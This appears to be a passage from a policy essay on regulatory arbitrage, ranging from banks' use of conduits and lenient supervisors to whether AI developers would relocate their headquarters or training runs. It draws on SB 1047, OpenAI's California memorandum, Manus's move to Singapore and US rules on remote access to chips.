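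In exchange, the agencies proposed a conversion factor of 20% for short-term liquidity lines. According to the Federal Register notice, seven commenters called this too high, and one warned that American banks would lose ground to foreign banks and non-bank lenders. The agencies largely agreed and cut the factor to 10%, reasoning that such lines had rarely produced losses. The record they relied on did not include a crisis like the one that followed.

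The agencies refused one request, to exclude conduit assets from the leverage ratio, a simpler test that compares a bank's capital with its total assets without risk weights. Most large American banks got around this test as well. Under the new accounting rule, a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet if an outside investor took on the conduit's expected loss. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. Banks sold notes that covered about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $10 million on a $10 billion pool, and kept nearly all the risk of large losses. Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

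The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing rapidly again in late 2004. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The credit boom of those years could also explain this growth, but mortgage companies and other sponsors outside commercial banking did not increase their use of these guarantees after 2004, which makes the capital rule a more likely cause.

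### Money market funds

The main buyers of conduit paper were money market funds, which offered savers a second way around banking rules. A money market fund pools customers' cash, buys short-term debt and lets customers withdraw at any time, traditionally at a fixed price of $1 a share. To a customer it looks much like a bank account, but the funds did not have to meet banks' capital or reserve requirements or pay deposit-insurance premiums. They spread in the United States in the 1970s because they could pay market interest rates when Regulation Q stopped banks from doing so.

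By the 2000s, a saver could put money in a fund that bought short-term debt from a conduit, an entity that held a bank's loans. Together, the fund and the conduit turned short-term savings into longer-term loans, as a bank does, with very little capital behind them. The law restricted the funds to highly rated debt, and the conduits' debt got the ratings it needed because banks guaranteed it.

The funds had no government insurance until investors ran on them in 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, the Reserve Primary Fund, a large fund that had lent to it, could no longer repay $1 a share. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the US Treasury stopped the run by guaranteeing shares in funds that joined its scheme. This was an example of Kane's squatter's right, because so many people used the funds that the government could not easily let them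 fail.

### Choosing a supervisor

American banks could also choose who enforced the rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions, known as thrifts, and states and federal agencies shared supervision of other banks. A bank could switch supervisors by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated.

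The OTS had a financial reason to attract large firms. It was funded by fees from the companies it supervised and competed with other agencies for those companies, UPI (2008) reported. One thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. ProPublica's *Banks' Favorite Toothless Regulator* reports that the agency called its banks "customers" and wanted to spare them "regulatory intrusion".

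The mortgage lender Countrywide switched regulators from the OCC to the OTS in 2007, bringing fees worth about 5% of the OTS's budget. The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the company wanted less scrutiny of its lending, and the OCC had moved against reckless subprime loans in late 2005. An OTS official said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment. Because the housing boom was ending by 2007 and Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans under its earlier supervisor, the switch is better evidence of the company's motives than of the harm caused by weak supervision.

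In 2008, federal authorities seized IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey, three of the largest thrifts supervised by the OTS. These failures are weaker evidence against the OTS than they seem, because thrift charters required the firms to keep most of their assets in mortgage lending, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the whole of the insurer AIG because the group owned a small thrift. Scott Polakoff, an OTS official, told senators in 2009 that the agency had also been an "acceptable regulator" for international operations. When one senator said he had assumed AIG had no such regulator, Polakoff replied, "I'm the one", LAist reported. The OTS (2010) later argued that AIG's Financial Products unit, whose London trades led to the bailout, had never done business with the thrift, and that Congress had designed the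 agency's powers over parent companies mainly to protect thrifts. By that account, AIG had a single group supervisor on paper, but the agency's powers were poorly suited to the group's main risk.

Poor judgement also played a part. In August 2008, a month before the government rescued AIG, OTS officials told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they were "generally comfortable" with the company's access to cash. The New York Fed disagreed, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

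Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other federal agencies took over its work the next year. The Act also restricted charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders. But banks can still choose between a state and a national charter, and the choice affects how strictly examiners treat them.

Comparing banks under different supervisors would not prove that some supervisors are more lenient, because weak banks may seek out lenient ones. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation set by law, in which federal and state examiners take turns at the same bank on a fixed schedule, so the bank cannot pick its examiner. In the version published in 2014, federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset this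 by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners, perhaps because those examiners made them admit to more bad loans.

The difference varied with the federal agency that shared supervision with the state. The Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at banks it supervised jointly, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made 65% at its own, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve. More downgrades do not prove better judgement, and the study did not track banks that changed charter. But it showed that regulators can apply identical rules more or less strictly, which gives a bank a reason to seek a more lenient one.

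### Basel II, Basel III and lenders outside the rules

European countries were adopting Basel II when the crisis began, while American commercial banks were still under Basel I. Basel II made liquidity lines more expensive but lowered the risk weights on highly rated securities, which many conduits held. It also let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, so a bank could lower its capital requirement by producing a lower estimate, without setting up a conduit.

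After the crisis, new accounting rules brought most American conduits back onto bank balance sheets, and in 2010 regulators withdrew the exclusion they had made permanent in 2004. Also in 2010, the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III, which required more and better capital and introduced an international leverage ratio of 3%. Under that ratio, a bank with the $10 billion pool on its own books needs at least $300 million of capital for it, whatever the risk weights. If the bank reduced the pool's risk weight from 100% to 20%, the 8% rule would require only $160 million, but the bank would still need $300 million to meet the leverage ratio.

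The leverage ratio has its own weakness because it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank close to the limit has reason to prefer the risky loan. The Basel Committee gave much the same reason in 1988 for preferring risk weights. Using both tests makes each harder to avoid but also makes the rulebook more complex. Giannetti (2026), who traced bank regulation from 1990 to the present, asks whether this complexity makes the rules more effective or mainly distorts the supply of credit.

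Stricter rules for banks also give an advantage to lenders the rules don't cover. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that shadow banking, meaning bank-like lending by less regulated firms, grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008. After the financial crisis, specialist mortgage companies and investment funds took over some of the lending that had become more expensive for banks. In 2013, for example, American agencies warned banks about lending to companies with very high debts, and non-bank lenders took over part of that lending.

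This shift can make the system safer if it moves losses from insured deposits to investors who understand the risk and can afford it. But many non-bank lenders borrow from banks, and the conduits showed that a bank can still lose money on loans it has moved off its balance sheet. Regulators also usually know less about lenders they do not supervise.

### Do crises still bring tighter rules?

Kane's dialectic assumes that regulators eventually respond, even if late. History offers some support. Dagher (2018) examined ten famous financial booms and busts since the 18th century and found that governments repeatedly loosened rules during the boom and tightened them after the crash. But this sample leaves out booms that ended quietly.

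Newer research also supports the first half of the cycle, in which looser rules lead to more risk. *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes* (2026), a Federal Reserve paper, links liberalisation to a rise in GDP that lasts two to four years and then fades, followed by a higher risk of crisis. These booms and busts followed only liberalisations that directly expanded the supply of credit. By the paper's estimates, people still gain from such liberalisations on balance, unless their aversion to risk is above a moderately high level.

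The second half of the cycle looks less reliable. In *Has the Regulatory Cycle Weakened?*, Albers, Nützenadel and Scheib (2026) built an index of ten kinds of banking rule in 14 countries over the past century. They too found that deregulation went with greater appetite for risk and more credit. But governments' response to crises changed greatly over time, and they conclude that the cycle has weakened. They connect this to the financial trilemma, the idea that a country cannot have a stable financial system, open financial markets and full national control of its financial rules all at once.

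That idea fits the Eurodollar episode, in which the United States gave up rules it could not enforce abroad. But the study is weaker evidence about the cause. Banking crises are rare, so even a century of data from 14 countries contains few of them, and much besides capital flows changed over the period. Albers and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the trilemma, so other explanations remain possible, such as stronger bank lobbying or central banks that now contain crises before voters demand new laws. A weaker average response also does not mean that governments no longer respond. Basel III tightened rules substantially, and countries achieved this by acting together, as the trilemma suggests they must.

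The United States is now undoing some of that tightening. Its regulators have cut the leverage requirement for the largest banks' main subsidiaries by nearly 30% and are also loosening risk-based rules, according to *Donald Trump's deregulatory drive will cause another financial crisis*, a strongly critical essay in The Economist. *Nearly two decades after the global financial crisis* (Ekberg, 2026) describes how concern about growth and competitiveness has moved to the centre of the debate over Basel III. In Switzerland, by contrast, proposals would require UBS, which took over the failing Credit Suisse in 2023, to hold substantially more capital.

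## Would AI developers move their headquarters or incorporation?

AI developers have less to gain from moving their headquarters or incorporation than American banks, which could change their supervisor by changing their charter. Market-access rules would still bind a developer that moved. Some developers have still benefited from the possibility that they might leave. OpenAI warned in 2024 that companies would leave California over a safety bill, and in 2025 its leaders reportedly discussed leaving over a dispute about its corporate structure, but it stayed both times. Manus, a smaller company with Chinese roots, moved to Singapore, but China still cancelled its sale to Meta.

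### Incorporation, headquarters and place of business

A company's place of incorporation is the jurisdiction under whose law it was formed. That law sets the powers of the board, the rights of shareholders and the duties of directors. The company's headquarters is where its senior managers work. A place of business is anywhere it has customers, staff or assets. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco and customers worldwide.

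| Location | Rules that usually follow it | What a move changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Directors' duties, shareholders' rights, some taxes | The company gets a new corporate law but owes the same duties to customers and the public |
| Headquarters | Local tax and employment rules | Jobs and tax revenue leave, but market-access rules still apply |
| Place of business | Safety, consumer and charity rules for anyone operating there | The company escapes only by giving up its customers, staff or assets there |

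Companies sometimes reincorporate to come under different corporate law. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, but its cars remained subject to the same safety rules.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI shows how two states' laws can overlap. Delaware law sets the duties of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but California's Attorney General also supervises the nonprofit, because the state's charity law covers organisations from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. Moving the headquarters to Texas would not change either arrangement. SB 53 likewise defines frontier developers by the computation they use in training, not by their location.

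### SB 1047 and the warning that companies would leave

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further than SB 53. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) explained that developers would have had to test these models, limit any significant risks they found and be able to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to keep a written safety plan, report incidents to the Attorney General and pass a yearly outside audit.

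OpenAI opposed California's AI models bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave the state if the bill passed. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a coalition against the bill, publicised a consultancy's prediction that "substantial portions" of the industry would close or move. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* reports that one AI-related sector employed 111,259 people in the state in 2023 and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These figures measure the size of the industry but don't show how many companies would leave. If a tenth of the jobs left, the state would lose roughly $186 million a year in income tax from that sector.

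Wiener called the warning a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to companies elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. In the earlier formula, p, the chance that the old rule still applies after a move, would be close to 1 for any developer that kept its Californian customers, so moving its headquarters would save almost nothing. A developer based in another state might have had a somewhat better chance of challenging the law, since the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in others, but that is a weak reason to move thousands of staff.

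Wiener amended the bill before the final vote, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping a planned regulatory body. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier version, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its harms.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not say he vetoed the bill because companies might leave, though he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a count the Chamber had also used.

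Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence that the threat to leave worked. Eight members of Congress had also asked him to reject the bill, Nancy Pelosi had opposed it publicly, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li had argued that it would hurt small developers. Any of these may have influenced him more than OpenAI's letter. Because of the veto, we also can't tell whether the companies would have left. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco after Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, but that law requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

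### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

During a 2025 dispute over charity law, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring, the Wall Street Journal reported. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its investors wanted shares in a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were both reviewing the restructuring and could have sued to stop it. A group of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions urged California to protect the charity's assets. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the outcome, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

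Leaving California would have given OpenAI little legal advantage. California could still have supervised the nonprofit as long as it did business or held assets there, and Delaware's review depended on where OpenAI had incorporated. But the company's departure could have hurt California economically. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the heart of the state's economy. Asianet Newsable, summarising a later Journal report, called this "a subtle hint" that OpenAI's departure would take away jobs and capital. San Francisco's mayor also phoned the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stress that the company was still in the city.

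Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly took a softer line in private. About two weeks before the deal closed, he told Bonta that OpenAI wanted to stay and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan. Bonta had been ready to sue but held back after the company agreed to several conditions, which the two sides set out in the memorandum of 27 October 2025.

The next day, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among the concessions he had secured. The commitment in the memorandum is weaker. Clause 1 provides that the nonprofit and the new for-profit company will have their headquarters in the state, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors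 concluded that those duties required a move, clause 1 would allow it.

Under clause 19(d), the nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. The clause doesn't ban a move, and the memorandum gives the Attorney General no express power to forbid one, but the notice period gives him time to prepare a legal challenge. Under clause 20, a notice counts as filed only once it includes all the material facts, and he can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

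The memorandum also confirms that a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the for-profit board must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits. OpenAI had already agreed in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in exchange for OpenAI staying in California. Still, he presented the company's continued residence as something he had won, although Altman had reportedly told him that OpenAI would stay whatever he decided.

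### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic a reason to leave the country. The Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States, according to *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026).

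Later that month Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and values that he thought would suit the company. He did not explain how the move could be done and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the order, and Anthropic stayed in the United States.

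A European headquarters might not have helped Anthropic much. If the order rested on export controls, as Commerce Department restrictions of this kind usually do, it would have applied to technology developed in the United States even after that technology left the country. Sending the models, Anthropic's main asset, to a European subsidiary could itself have counted as an export requiring the department's permission. The company would also still have depended on American chips and data centres.

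The offer was also unusual as an invitation to arbitrage, because Austria was offering relief from a national security order. Europe has the stricter safety law, and that law already covered the models Anthropic sold there. National security orders may well give developers a stronger reason to look abroad than safety laws do, since SB 53 requires reports, while the Commerce Department's order cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers for two products.

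### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its technology coordinates several AI models, so it is not a frontier developer, but its case is the clearest example of what can happen when an AI company actually relocates.

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* sets out the history of Manus. Engineers at a company founded in Beijing in 2022 built the early version. A sister company, Butterfly Effect, appeared in Singapore around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore in the middle of that year. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range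 from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese start-ups often move their holding companies abroad to reach foreign investors and to operate under more flexible rules on exports, data and investment. The second motive is regulatory arbitrage, although the rules these companies avoid protect China's technology and data and have little to do with AI safety.

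China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with several sets of rules, including those on technology exports and data transfers. In March, media reported that Beijing had stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (The Peninsula, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the sale and told the parties to withdraw. The order was one sentence long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

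An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so the Commission needed grounds to review the deal. According to Chambers, it probably relied on Chinese law that allows a security review of investments that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China. The Singaporean company's research, founders and early team all came from China, so buying it could count as indirectly buying a Chinese business. Once the Commission finds a threat to national security, it can make the parties restore the situation that existed before the deal, and they cannot appeal. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no legal entity, perhaps to stress that the company's address did not matter.

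Since the order gave no reasons, nobody outside the Commission knows how strong a company's connection to China must be for it to intervene. China let Manus move in 2025 and acted only after the sale to Meta, so a company that relocated and stayed independent might have met no resistance. But a sale is one of the main ways founders and investors get paid, so losing that option removes much of the value of moving.

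Singapore did not try to protect Manus after it moved there. Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said in July that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A company that moves to escape its home regulator needs a host government willing to take its side, and Singapore had good relations with China to consider.

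Undoing Meta's deal with Manus took months. Meta had already absorbed Manus's staff and technology, and the selling investors had received their money, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. The original investors were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026).

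In August Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that, to comply with regulators, it would delete data that some users had created since the day of the sale, though they could back it up first and restore it afterwards. The notice listed the United States and Singapore as the places where Manus stored data. On 8 October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

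The move did not ruin Manus, but it failed to free the company from its home regulator when the most money was at stake. China issued its order about four months after the sale was announced, using a review system that had existed since 2021 and gave its officials wide discretion. American regulators took three years to close part of the gap in their swap rules because they had to write a new rule.

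China has since made similar moves harder. Its securities regulator is pushing companies that want to list in Hong Kong to use a Chinese company instead of an offshore parent, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. The United States might also resist if one of its leading developers tried to sell itself abroad. Zhou compares the Chinese review with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can also look past a deal's legal form and recommend blocking it.

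### What it costs to move a parent company

Moving a parent company to another country is expensive even when no government objects. In September 2026 the German start-up Langdock, which gives businesses access to AI models, moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls this "highly unusual" and puts the cost in the millions. *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) reports that the company wanted more "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology and law, and planned to invest in its own data centre. Langdock paid to move towards the jurisdiction with the stricter AI law, which suggests that customers' trust and market access can outweigh the burden of regulation.

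Tax is often the largest cost of moving. When a company changes its parent, a government may tax the rise in its value as if the owners had sold it, even though they have received no cash. At a hypothetical tax rate of 20%, a start-up that had gained $10 million in value would owe $2 million, and a developer that had gained $100 billion would owe $20 billion. By comparison, the largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

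German start-ups often set up an American parent company when they first raise money, a step called a Delaware flip. They rarely do this just before listing on a stock exchange, mainly for tax reasons, according to Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026). American tax law also adds an obstacle for companies moving out of the United States. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the United States generally keeps taxing it as an American company, unless it has substantial business in the new country.

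Established developers are therefore the least likely to change their legal home, but they have the most influence when they talk about doing so. Choosing a jurisdiction is cheapest when a company is founded, because it has few staff and little value to tax. If strict rules discourage founders from starting companies in a place, the effect would be hard to see in a list of companies that moved, because no one would announce a departure.

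### Are exit threats bluff?

There is a good case that developers would not move. A new headquarters would not have freed OpenAI from SB 1047 or from California's charity law, and Altman reportedly told Bonta that the company would stay even if it lost. OpenAI also relies on California for staff and ideas, and the memorandum credits the state with much of the company's growth. A developer that left would lose these advantages and still be subject to the same rules.

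But officials bear the consequences if they dismiss a threat to leave and the companies follow through. Suppose a governor thinks there is a 5% chance that a safety law will drive out the sector that pays $1.86 billion a year in income tax. The expected loss is $93 million a year, and voters would notice the closed offices. If the law prevented a disaster, no one would get much credit. A cautious politician might therefore soften the law even without believing that the companies will leave.

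Wiener's reply addresses only part of this problem. A law that still applies to a company after it leaves the state cannot keep the company's jobs there. A governor who cares mostly about jobs has to judge whether a company would leave out of anger, or to discourage other states from copying the law, even though leaving would save it nothing on compliance.

California's record suggests that threats to leave have some effect. Officials negotiated over OpenAI's location, and Bonta publicized the company's promise to stay, which it can reverse with three weeks' notice. The evidence doesn't show that he or Newsom gave up a particular safety requirement to keep a developer in the state. Showing that would take internal records, or a case in which officials dropped a requirement after a threat and no other opponent had asked them to.

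## Would AI developers move training to another country?

A developer can train its models in another country without moving its headquarters or customers. Chinese companies have done this to use American chips that trade controls kept them from importing. Training abroad would do little to help a developer avoid safety rules, because the main safety laws depend on where a company sells its models or how much computation it uses. The place of training has mattered most in copyright law.

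### What fixes the site of a training run

Chips make up most of the cost of a large training run, and they sell for about the same price everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing computing power differs between them by only 12–20%. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity.

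The price of power matters little compared with the cost of computing. For example, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours and about 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to *Chase* (Sandor, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Power that cost €100 less per megawatt-hour would have saved Meta about €2.2 million, while the computing itself would have cost about $62 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

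Getting power quickly matters much more than getting it cheaply. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for electricity to get the site running a year earlier.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt site cost $50–60 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI data centers* that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it grows about fivefold in two years, so a developer that paused to build a replacement abroad could fall far behind.

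Staff are less of an obstacle, because engineers can run a distant data centre over a network. They regularly save a model's state during training in case a machine fails, and they can resume elsewhere from a saved copy. As Sandor and colleagues note, one organisation may train a model in one region, refine it in another and serve customers from several more. Security is harder at a distance. A trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, so a developer has to trust both the operator of a foreign site and the government that could seize it.

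### Where the computing capacity is

About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same research. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

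The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has identified are all in the United States. The biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of that capacity.

These figures show where chips are, which is not always where their users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented foreign capacity in its estimate of China's supply, which is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). The central estimate is about 14% of the 20 million it gives for the leading chip designers' total output.

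Ownership and location also give governments different powers. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes the country where a firm is headquartered from the country where the activity takes place, and argues that neither connection alone gives a government control. Toma's *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a government can keep its influence over a company that moves abroad by controlling one critical input, such as chips or cloud computing.

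### How Chinese companies trained abroad

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls covered shipments of chips but not their use over a network. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, an arrangement that the technology site TechSpot described as lawful under the rules of the time. This gave the developer the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it, without the chips entering China.

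Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) concluded that both seem to have relied mainly on such sites for their most advanced models. Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, but they probably preferred other countries partly because American officials can collect intelligence less easily abroad.

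Rented foreign capacity makes up an estimated 23% of China's computing power in 2026, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of the demand for this capacity is for sites in South-East Asia, which implies that roughly 15% of China's total computing power is there. Garcia Herrero separately estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, though the share could be as high as 63% because the tenants of many buildings are unknown.

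Smugglers also moved chips into China, which is evasion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Companies determined to get the chips evidently used lawful and unlawful routes at the same time.

Chinese developers had an unusually strong reason to go abroad. Two leading Chinese chips perform about 55–75% below the H100, by Garcia Herrero's figures, and Nvidia has since released much faster products. Training abroad gave these companies a better supply of chips, their most important input. An American developer that left the United States to avoid a safety law would give up the best supply in the world. The Chinese case shows that companies can train remotely on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of whether they would do so to escape a duty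 to test models or report incidents.

### The American rule on remote access

American officials could have acted sooner. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could already attach conditions on cloud use to its export licences, but the Carnegie Endowment found that it had not historically done so. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have restricted overseas leasing to Chinese customers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

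Pressure to restrict remote access to chips returned in 2026, and the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). By August, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Chinese companies expected a new rule and rushed to reserve capacity before it came, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

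The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Under the rule's main test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

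"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so around 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

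Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports from them (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

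Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Unlike the Federal Reserve in 1969, BIS gave no lasting exemption for existing business, so companies that hurried to sign contracts in November may have gained only a few months.

The rule leaves some room for avoidance. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so companies have a reason to describe a cluster of chips as serving that purpose. It also depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so more Chinese start-ups may try to relocate as Manus did. In the text of the rule, officials made assertions about whether earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable, so the companies may face disputes about rentals they thought were lawful.

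It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told its local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) reports that the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027 and that lawmakers want to add further controls to the annual defence bill. The outcome may also depend on US trade talks with China, since the two countries' truce ends on 10 January.

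Regulators took about four years to follow the first chip controls with a rule on remote access, long enough for Chinese developers to train several generations of models.

### Why American developers are building in the Gulf

OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025. According to Epoch AI, it is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 is building and will operate with American companies. Five gigawatts equals about a quarter of the total power capacity of the 99 AI data centres in Epoch's main dataset.

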